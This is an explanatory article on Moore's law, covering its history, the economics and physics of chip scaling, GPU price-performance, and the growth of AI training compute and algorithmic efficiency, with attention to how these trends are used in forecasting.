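# Moore's law and its use in forecasting compute and AI timelines

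## What Moore's law says and what kept it going

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965, when the number was doubling every year, and changed the period to two years in 1975. The law describes what the chip industry achieved for about half a century, before transistors began shrinking more slowly, and nothing in physics requires the doubling. AI forecasters have used Moore's law, or looser versions such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's extension of the pattern to computing as a whole, to guess when machines will match the human brain.

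A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many electronic components and the wiring between them. The most important component is the transistor, a switch with no moving parts that lets one electrical signal turn another on or off. Manufacturers build many chips side by side on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. The yield is the share of chips that work.

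AI forecasters tend to confuse four quantities: transistors per chip, price-performance, training compute, and what AI systems can do. Price-performance is the computation per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. Training compute is the total computation used to train one AI model, usually measured in FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. Transistor counts do not measure what AI systems can do.

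A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. Doubling every two years means growing 1.41 times a year and 32 times in a decade. Doubling every eighteen months means growing 1.59 times a year and about 100 times in a decade, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Doubling every year means growing 1,024 times in a decade. Economists often quote a continuous rate instead, the natural logarithm of 2 divided by T, so "35% a year" in their papers describes the same two-year doubling as 1.41 times a year.

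### The 1965 argument was about cost

In the early 1960s, integrated circuits were used mostly in military equipment and cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that he wrote the 1965 article to persuade readers that integrated circuits would become the cheaper option.

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains why the cost per component is lowest at a particular circuit size. A simple circuit needs a piece of silicon and a package whether it holds five components or ten. Adding components spreads that expense, so the cost of each falls almost in inverse proportion to their number. But a circuit with more components is more likely to be defective, so yields drop, and past some point the cost of discarded chips outweighs the savings. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components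 per circuit.

Critics thought low yields would make the idea unworkable. Factories of the time made single transistors with yields of 10 to 20%. If a circuit needs eight working transistors and each has a 20% chance of working, only about one circuit in 390,000 will work. Moore replied that yields depended on effort. A chemical reaction can have an equilibrium that caps its yield, but chips had no comparable limit, so manufacturers could raise yields as far as was profitable.

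The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been roughly doubling every year. Moore's graph ran from a single transistor in 1959 to a device of about sixty components in Fairchild's laboratory in 1965. That is about six doublings in six years, and ten more by 1975 would give about 65,000 components. Moore calculated that, at the spacing manufacturers already used, 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, on wafers an inch or more across.

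So the quantity that doubled in 1965 was the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, not the largest number anyone could build. Later retellings usually drop this distinction. Moore did not put much weight on the exact slope. In September 1997 he told Gibbs, an editor at Scientific American, in *Gordon E. Moore*, that the precision "wasn't even important for the argument", which only had to show that in ten years the cheapest components would be those in very complex chips.

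### Why one year became two

Moore's extrapolation held up far better than he expected. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) plotted the most complex circuits of each year, rather than the size that was cheapest per component, and found them close to the predicted yearly doubling. He also tried to work out what had produced the roughly 65,000-fold rise in complexity since 1959.

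Part of the increase came from larger chips, as the area of the largest had grown about 20 times. Another part came from finer lines, which were about 25 micrometres wide in the first integrated circuits of 1961 and 5 micrometres wide in the 1975 device. Because a component's area shrinks with the square of its width, finer lines and spacings let about 32 times as many components fit into the same space, based on the trend over the whole period. Together, these two changes account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that used less of the silicon for isolation and wiring and more for working components.

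These factors multiply, so they are easier to compare as doublings. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, 32 is 5, and 100 is 6.6, which makes about sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Cleverness had contributed the most, but Moore expected at most another factor of four from it. The 1975 device was a charge-coupled memory, which stores data as packets of charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. The electrodes were packed as closely as possible, with no contacts between them, so there was little wasted space left to remove. Progress in chip area and line width showed no sign of slowing, but together they had supplied only 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. According to the 2006 account, Moore rounded cleverness's share up to half, so without it there would be half as many doublings, or one every two years.

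The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, explains the slowdown somewhat differently, saying that newer data included more microprocessors, which are less dense than memories. That may have helped flatten the curve, but the 1975 paper bases its forecast on the end of gains from cleverness.

Moore correctly forecast that doubling would slow to every two years, but the change came earlier than he predicted. He expected charge-coupled memories to sustain yearly doubling until the end of the decade. They failed as products because stray radiation from the packaging could erase stored bits, and the rate slowed at once. A forecast that assumed five more years of yearly doubling would have been almost six times too high from 1980 onwards. In the same paper, Moore noted that wafers had been growing about as fast as chips and should continue to grow. A colleague at Intel later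 calculated that this trend would lead to a 57-inch wafer by 2000, but the industry only got to 12 inches.

The popular eighteen-month version of Moore's law came from David House, another Intel executive. According to *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003), House reasoned that the changes in chips would make computer performance double every eighteen months. Performance can grow faster than the component count because smaller transistors also switch faster. Moore disowned the figure ("House said 18 months, not me"), and Kanellos put the actual doubling time of computer power at around 20 months. A reader who mistakenly applies House's figure to transistor counts would expect a hundredfold increase over ten years, rather than the 32-fold increase that Moore's two-year doubling gives.

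### A forecast that became a target

Much of the pressure to keep pace with Moore's law came from competition. Moore described the chip business as selling real estate, and said finished silicon had sold for about a billion dollars an acre for decades. At a fixed price per area, doubling the number of transistors halves the price of each one. A firm one generation behind therefore sells half as many transistors for the same price, and its transistors are slower.

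Firms could also use the known trend to predict how fast their rivals would move. Moore told Gibbs that the law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people knew they had to stay on the curve and "put the effort in to make it happen". He called it the best thing he had ever done for the Japanese semiconductor industry. Memory chip capacity quadrupled at each step, from one to four to 16 to 64 megabits, so Japanese companies could see for the first time where the industry was going.

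In the early 1990s the American chip industry wrote the target down in a national technology roadmap, and an international one followed at the end of the decade. Making a chip takes equipment, materials and design methods from many separate suppliers, and suppliers could see from the roadmaps what they had to have ready and when. The formal goal was a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, each doubling the density of components. Moore wrote that once companies saw that everyone was on a three-year schedule, they moved to two years to get ahead of one another.

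The last International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, published in 2016, covered the period to 2030. According to HPCwire, it firmly predicted that Moore's law would continue for some time, but expected that shrinking transistors would stop being economical in 2021. A broader roadmap covering devices and whole systems replaced it.

### What the doubling cost in research

Meeting the target set by Moore's law took increasing research effort. Moore told Gibbs in 1997 that Intel would spend about $2.5 billion on research and development that year, up from about $1.9 billion the year before, and that advances engineers once made "relatively casually" now took teams of PhDs. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured this increase in effort.

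In their accounting, the growth rate of chip density equals, by definition, the number of researchers times the productivity of each. They took the growth rate as constant at 35% a year, the continuous form of a two-year doubling. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the average income of college-educated men, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. This "effective" number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year. The industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years to keep chip density doubling every two.

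The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted. Firms like IBM and Samsung do a lot of research unrelated to chip density, so Bloom and colleagues used the firms' patents to estimate the relevant share. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 on their narrowest count of the whole industry and 26 on their broadest. Counting Intel alone gives a factor of 347, mostly because Intel started small, with 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. If the early records miss firms that have since vanished, the true rise in effort was smaller than estimated, but such gaps seem unlikely to account for a factor of 8.

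Whether research productivity fell depends on how output is measured. Bloom and colleagues count a fixed percentage improvement as a fixed amount of output, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Two-year doublings from 1971 to 2014 multiply the transistor count about three million times, so measured by transistors added to a chip, each effective researcher became more than 100,000 times as productive. Both measures are correct, but a forecaster who extends an exponential curve needs the percentage measure because it shows how research effort has to keep growing for the curve to continue.

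If research effort had stopped growing while productivity kept falling at 6.8% a year, the growth rate would have halved in about ten years, and the doubling time would have gone from two years to four. This probably overstates the slowdown, since productivity would have fallen more slowly with flat effort. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell so fast in semiconductors because effort rose so fast, with more researchers using up the easier improvements sooner.

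### Time or experience

If the doubling depended on effort, the calendar may be the wrong thing to plot it against. An older rule leaves the calendar out. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from data on aeroplanes, that the cost of a product falls as a power of the total number of units ever made:

C = a · X^(−w)

Here C is the cost of one unit, X is cumulative production, and a and w are constants. Every doubling of X cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is learning by doing, with cumulative production used as a proxy for all the effort that has gone into the product.

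The rival rule has cost falling by a fixed percentage each year, whatever anyone makes. Economists often call this a generalized Moore's law; "time trend" is a safer name, since it concerns cost and applies to beer as well as to chips. The two rules look very different, but as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, they coincide whenever production grows exponentially. Let cumulative production be X = b · e^(gt), where t is time and g the growth rate. Put that into Wright's formula:

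C = a · b^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

The first part, a · b^(−w), is a constant. The rest declines exponentially at the rate w times g, exactly as a time trend would. Fitting curves to such data cannot show whether experience or the passage of time brought the cost down.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked this on cost and production records for 62 technologies, from chemicals to memory chips, each covering 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each rule to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law forecast slightly better than the time trend, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between the two rules. The two rules performed similarly for the reason Sahal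 gave, that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A rule that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law had only a slight advantage and that the two rules usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

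How large the misses are matters more to a forecaster than which rule wins. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. The forecast takes the latest cost and extends the average of the last m yearly changes. In the simplest version of the model the squared error τ years ahead then grows in proportion to

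τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from estimating the average rate of change from only m years of data. With five years of data and a 20-year horizon, the terms are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from uncertainty about that rate.

They tested this with 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but its simplest version underestimated the squared errors by about half. The fit became close once they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. They had dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. This makes the result look better than it should, since someone forecasting at the time would not have known which ones to leave out.

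Transistors were among the fastest improvers in the set. Their cost fell by about 39% a year, compared with 10% or less for most chemicals, but fast improvers also had larger shocks. The corrected formula, applied to the transistor's 38 years of data, gives a central forecast that cost will fall by a factor of about 150 over ten years, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 50 to 470. This leaves little doubt that cost will fall, but it is a poor guide to the year in which cost will reach a given level.

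There is less evidence about the component count itself. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. Every count from 2014 to 2018 fell inside the predicted range, but those four years cover only two doublings. The review also describes a comparison on six energy technologies in which expert judgement, Wright's law and the time trend all underestimated how fast costs would fall.

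Forecasts from Wright's law and the time trend differ when production stops growing at a constant exponential rate. Nagy and colleagues give the example of solar panels, whose production was doubling about every three years while their cost fell by about 10% a year. By Wright's law, each doubling of production therefore cut costs by about 26%. If production began to double every eighteen months, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by about 18% a year, while the time trend would still predict 10%. If output levelled off instead, cumulative production would take longer and longer to double, so Wright's law would predict that costs fall more and more slowly, while the time trend would still predict 10% a year.

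Moore recalled that during part of the 1970s the industry more than doubled the cumulative number of transistors ever made each year, but by 2006 that growth had slowed. Under Wright's law, the slowdown is a reason to expect costs to fall more slowly, while a forecast based on the time trend would not change. The data on the 62 technologies can't show which method is right, because they include too few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially. The chip industry's record can't easily separate the effects of time, production and research either, because research effort rose along with the other two.

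## Where chip progress has slowed and where it has continued

For about thirty years, smaller transistors also switched faster and used less energy per operation. Those side benefits mostly ended in the mid-2000s, but transistor counts kept rising. How much chips have improved since then depends heavily on what one measures.

### Dennard scaling

The side benefits of shrinking transistors are known as Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens if a designer divides all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, κ. The concentration of impurities in the silicon has to be multiplied by κ so that the smaller transistor still switches properly.

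From one generation of chips to the next, transistor dimensions and voltage typically shrank by a factor κ of about 1.4. Each transistor then took up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. Because voltage and distance shrank together, the electric field inside the transistor stayed the same, and electrons crossed a shorter gap at the same speed. The transistor switched in about 70% of the previous time, so the chip's clock, the signal that paces its steps, could run 1.4 times faster.

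The energy for each switch is proportional to C · V², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge it takes to raise the voltage of a wire. C falls by κ and V² by κ², so the energy falls by κ³, a factor of about 2.8. Power per unit area is the number of transistors in that area times the capacitance, the clock speed and the square of the voltage. In one generation it changes by

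κ² · (1/κ) · κ · (1/κ²) = 1

A new chip of the same size could do 2.8 times as many operations per second as the old one without giving off more heat. Dennard and colleagues built transistors of two sizes, differing by a factor of κ = 5, and the measured currents matched closely after rescaling.

They also found that shrinking a transistor does not change how sharply it turns off. Below the turn-on voltage, the current falls exponentially as the voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature. In 1974 this looked like a problem mainly for memory circuits.

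### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns off by raising an energy barrier against electrons, but heat gives electrons a range of energies, so a few always get over. The height of the barrier is the threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two.

A transistor's leakage rises about tenfold for each 100 millivolts taken off its threshold voltage, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Leakage did not matter when thresholds were around 800 millivolts, but lowering them to 300 millivolts multiplies it by about 100,000. By the 90-nanometre generation of the mid-2000s, leakage was adding noticeably to total chip power, and voltages almost stopped falling. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) puts the turning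 point one generation earlier, at 130 nanometres. It also notes that designers accept some leakage on purpose, since total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power.

With the voltage fixed, the last term in the formula becomes 1, and power per unit area doubles every generation. Even if clock speed stays the same, power per unit area rises 1.4 times. Processors were already close to the limit for air cooling, which the National Research Council put at about 130 watts per chip, because designers had been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed by having chips do less work in each cycle. Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004, and *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) attributes the decision to this power limit. Clock speeds have risen slowly since. *Technologies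 and Computing Paradigms* (2022) gives 3 gigahertz for chips of 2008 and 5 to 6 gigahertz for those of 2022, so speeds at most doubled in fourteen years.

### Many slow processors instead of one fast one

The fastest single processors had become very energy-inefficient. If both were built with the same manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 would be about 6 times faster than the older i486 but would draw 23 times the power, so it would use about four times as much energy per instruction.

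From the mid-2000s, manufacturers put several processors, called cores, on each chip because several slower cores can do the same work as one fast core with less energy. If a task splits evenly in two, two cores at half the clock speed do as much work per second as one at full speed. Each step can take longer, so the cores can run at a lower voltage. Energy per operation is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 20% drop in voltage cuts it by 36%. This only helps with work that can be split into parts. Much ordinary software can't be, but a neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, a task that splits very well.

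Adding cores did not restore the earlier gains in efficiency. A speaker quoted by insideHPC said that each new generation used to improve performance per watt by a factor of 2.8, as Dennard's formula predicts, but now improves it by a factor of about 1.3.

Koomey's law describes the longer-run trend in computing's energy efficiency. In 2011 Jonathan Koomey and several colleagues found that the number of computations per joule (the energy a one-watt device uses in a second) had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s. From about 2000 the doubling time lengthened to roughly 2.6 years, which reduces the efficiency gain over a decade from about 83-fold to about 14-fold.

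### Has Moore's law ended?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead in 2022, and Intel's chief executive claimed the opposite a few days later, according to Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink*. In a keynote published by Nvidia (2026), Huang still maintained that "Moore's Law has run out of steam" and said that computing needed a new approach, by which he meant the kind of specialised chips that Nvidia sells.

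Huang described Moore's law as performance doubling every couple of years at about the same price, which is a claim about price-performance rather than transistor counts. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) criticizes the popular press for making the same substitution, using "Moore's law" to mean the combined effect of more transistors, Dennard scaling and better processor design. By Huang's definition, the law began to fail when Dennard scaling broke down.

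Intel based its case on the number of transistors in a package, which can hold several pieces of silicon wired together. That number can grow even if transistors stop shrinking. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, was aiming for a trillion transistors in one package by 2030, up from about 100 billion in 2022. Even that target would mean a doubling every 2.4 years, a little slower than Moore's law.

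There is now good evidence that progress on single chips has slowed. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, plotted the average number of transistors on general-purpose processors for each year from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The data came from a database Koomey built with colleagues at MIT. Some of the slowdown may come from what manufacturers chose to sell, because the graph shows the average processor rather than the most complex one, which Moore's 1975 paper used.

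Transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area, has recently grown more slowly than Moore's law predicts. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, introduced its 3-nanometre process in 2023. The densest chips made with it are about 35% denser than the densest chips of 2020. Doubling every two years would have made them 2.8 times as dense. John Hennessy, a computer architect at Stanford, noted in a 2026 lecture that new generations also arrive less often than they used to.

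Progress has slowed more for SRAM, the memory built into processors. SRAM keeps data next to the circuits that do arithmetic, and it takes up a large part of many chips. Its cells had almost stopped shrinking by the 3-nanometre generation. TSMC and Intel claim a gain of just under 20% for the generation after that.

Cost per transistor is the measure closest to what Moore wrote about in 1965, and the hardest to check, because manufacturers keep their prices private. The *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2026) reports that the cost of making a given area of chip has risen. Fitting more transistors into that area therefore no longer reduces the cost of each one proportionally. If density and the cost per area both rise by 35%, a transistor costs the same as before.

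Transistor density no longer doubles every two years. The number of transistors per package can keep growing at close to the old rate as long as customers will pay for more silicon, but this growth doesn't bring the falling costs that made Moore's law useful for forecasting.

### What happened to AI chips

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. GPU performance has grown faster than transistor counts. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each specification.

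The results depend on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits make a number less precise but easier to process. Performance doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic, long the standard format for training AI models, and every 1.67 years in 32-bit arithmetic. In the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need, it doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on how many 64-bit units the chip had. On Nvidia's best chips, 64-bit performance has fallen since 2022, as designers gave the chip space to formats that AI uses.

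GPU launch prices doubled about every five years, and power draw doubled about every fifteen. The price of each year's best GPU doubled faster, every 3.4 years, and its power draw rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

Part of the 16-bit gain can't happen again. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware until 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit figures for earlier chips. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers in one operation. Together these changes raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. The figures are theoretical peaks that chips can't sustain for long, and real programs may speed up more slowly.

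Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang, is a faster version of the trend. In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in AI computation over eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP per second on a 2016 chip to 20,000 trillion on a 2024 chip. That is a doubling every 0.8 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second for 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so this switch accounts for a factor of about 4. The second figure also assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because the data contain enough zeros, which gives another factor of 2. Without this combined factor of 8, the gain is about 130-fold, a doubling every 1.1 years.

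A customer whose model works well with 4-bit numbers may get the whole thousandfold gain. But the gain is a bad basis for a forecast, because the number of bits can only be halved twice more, from four to two and then to one.

### What a dollar buys

Higher prices cancel some of the gain in performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41% a year, which is the same as doubling every two years. They did not adjust for US inflation, which averaged about 2.5% a year over the period. Adjusting for it raises the growth rate to roughly 44%.

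Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter, so chips that sold in larger numbers count for more. Del Sozzo and colleagues gave every model in the catalogue the same weight and used launch prices, which they could not find for about a third of the chips. Large customers often negotiate their own prices instead of paying the launch price.

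Older estimates of growth in computation per dollar were lower. Two Epoch AI studies from 2023 and 2024 found about 30% a year. They covered 170 devices from several makers and tracked Tensor Cores and similar units separately from ordinary arithmetic units, so they left out the jump in computation per dollar when buyers switched to the newer units. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for a single series because both kinds of unit compete for the same space on a chip. This seems right for measuring how much AI computation a dollar buys. Baily and colleagues found that the price of computation fell by 24% a year, which amounts to about 32% more computation per dollar. Their data included gaming and laptop chips and left out Tensor Cores.

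Growth of 30% a year compounds to a 14-fold gain over ten years, 41% to 31-fold, and 49% to 54-fold. The 49% estimate covers the shortest period. Epoch AI notes that price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips, so an estimate made in mid-2024 would have shown almost no growth. In Farmer and Lafond's simplest model, about three quarters of the expected squared error in a ten-year forecast based on three years of data comes from uncertainty about the underlying rate.

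### The memory wall

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between a processor and its separate memory chips each second, doubled only every 3.4 years on Nvidia's GPUs. Large AI models do not fit in on-chip memory, so the processor must receive their data from those chips before working on it.

Over ten years, arithmetic speed that doubles every 1.43 years grows by a factor of 2^(10/1.43), or about 127, while memory bandwidth that doubles every 3.4 years grows by a factor of 2^(10/3.4), or about 8. The chip can then do about 16 times as many operations for each byte it receives, a gap engineers call the memory wall. A program that reuses each byte often enough will run up to 127 times faster, but one that uses each byte only once or twice will run about 8 times faster and leave most of the arithmetic units idle.

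Training usually reuses data heavily, because the chip applies the same model weights (the numbers a model learns) to many examples at once. Writing an answer for a single user takes much more reading from memory per calculation, because the chip has to read all the weights it needs for every word or part of a word. Serving many users together spreads those reads across their answers.

Manufacturers have found ways to reduce the time chips spend moving data to and from memory. Since 2016 Nvidia has used high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips and connects them through a very wide interface. The first version more than doubled the bandwidth of the previous generation, from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. Shorter number formats also help, because an 8-bit number takes half as long to move as a 16-bit one. A larger on-chip memory would avoid many of these transfers, but the SRAM cells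 it is made of have nearly stopped shrinking, so enlarging it takes up space that arithmetic units could use.

The speed of the links between chips is another limit. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs, which must exchange results at every step. Nvidia's fastest links went from 160 gigabytes per second per GPU in 2016 to 1,800 in 2024, an 11-fold rise, while the speed of 16-bit arithmetic rose about 130-fold. Links between separate racks of machines are slower. If a training step takes 10 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of communication, using ten times as many chips cuts the arithmetic to 1 second, but if the communication still takes 1 second, the step is only 5.5 times faster. Software can reduce this delay by overlapping some of the communication with arithmetic.

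### How far away the physical limits are

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k · T · ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, is rated at 1,100 watts and has a peak of 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, 85 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. The real gap is smaller because ordinary circuits discard their intermediate results, so one multiplication erases many bits. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, a round number chosen for illustration, the chip is about 85,000 times above the limit. Circuits that never erase anything could in principle use less energy than the limit,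 but nobody has built a competitive computer that way.

Other limits are much closer. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) puts the lowest workable supply voltage at around 200 millivolts, about a fifth of what chips used at the time. Energy use depends on the square of the voltage, so going that low would cut it by a factor of about 25. Circuits that run near or below the threshold voltage might use a hundredth of the energy, but they are slow, so it would take far more of them to do the same work in the same time.

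At the rate of Koomey's law since 2000, an 85,000-fold improvement would take about 43 years. Landauer's limit only sets a maximum efficiency, so it doesn't show whether engineers will find a way to reach it or whether anyone could afford to. In 2004 chips were even further from the limit than they are now, yet voltages stopped falling.

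## Why AI training compute has grown faster than chips improve

A dollar of AI hardware buys roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times as much computation each year as the year before, but the training compute of frontier models (the most compute-intensive of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have made up most of the difference by spending more money to buy more chips and run them for longer.

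### Measuring the growth

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 systems that were well known, large for their time and described in enough detail. Where they knew a network's design, they counted the additions and multiplications per training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, the two methods give about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

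Training compute in this sample doubled every 3.4 months. It rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, whereas doubling every two years would have given a 7-fold increase. An addendum covering systems back to 1959 found that before 2012, training compute doubled about every two years.

That pace was too expensive to last. OpenAI described it as roughly a factor of 10 a year and thought the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars. If price-performance improves 1.4 times a year, using ten times as much compute each year costs about seven times as much. At that rate, the cost of hardware for a run would rise from $5 million to about $600 billion in six years, more than half of what OpenAI estimated the world spends on hardware in a year ($1 trillion).

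AlphaGo Zero was also a poor endpoint for a trend because it used far more compute than other systems of its day, most of it to simulate games for training data. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while a 3.4-month doubling would have required several hundred times as much.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, whose group became Epoch AI, used a much larger sample of 123 milestone systems. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute in each period and found that compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. They treated the largest models separately from late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, and found that the compute used to train these models doubled every 9.9 months.

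The separate trend for large models is based on only 16 systems. Sevilla and colleagues chose them by intuition, then found a statistical rule that matched their choices, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Most of their disagreement with OpenAI comes from the years covered, since their own data for 2012 to 2017 alone give a doubling time of 3.7 months. In a later update, Epoch AI left out the two largest AlphaGo systems because including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

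By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate is based on language models that were among the five largest at release. The total increase was about 10,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would give an 8-fold increase over six years.

The trend is less certain for recent years, because companies now publish little about their training runs. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI had released that model a year earlier, so either growth had paused or companies had not disclosed larger runs.

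### More money, more chips, longer runs

Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance, that implies training compute should grow 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for the rest. The match is approximate because the price-performance figure only goes back to 2023.

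Developers have also spent more on training. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. For models such as GPT-4, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, while energy made up 2 to 6% of the total.

Epoch AI found that from 2018, the speed of the chips in large training runs grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the runs 1.53-fold. These multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute over the same period, because many models lack data on at least one factor. More chips contributed about 40% of the growth, longer runs a third and faster chips the rest.

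The 3.5-fold rise in cost already includes the extra chips and the longer runs, because a training budget covers both chips and the time they run. Multiplying the two breakdowns together would therefore count those increases twice.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a very long run will be overtaken by a shorter one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers added chips even faster.

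### Getting the same result with less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is a separate source of progress. Researchers measure it by how much less training compute a newer method needs to match an older result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

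Researchers have two main ways to estimate how quickly the compute language models need for a given performance falls. One is to pick a level of performance, find later models that reached it with less compute, and fit a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this wherever at least three models qualify. With so few points, the slope can be implausibly steep. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold in a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model relating performance to compute and date, which usually assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time.

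Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, collected estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The central estimates range from 3 to 20 times a year. Ho's own best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Benchmarks may exaggerate progress if developers train for them specifically, but most of the estimates poorly capture gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions.

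Researchers also disagree about what these numbers measure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The improvements and the switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, together accounted for a factor of 7.9.

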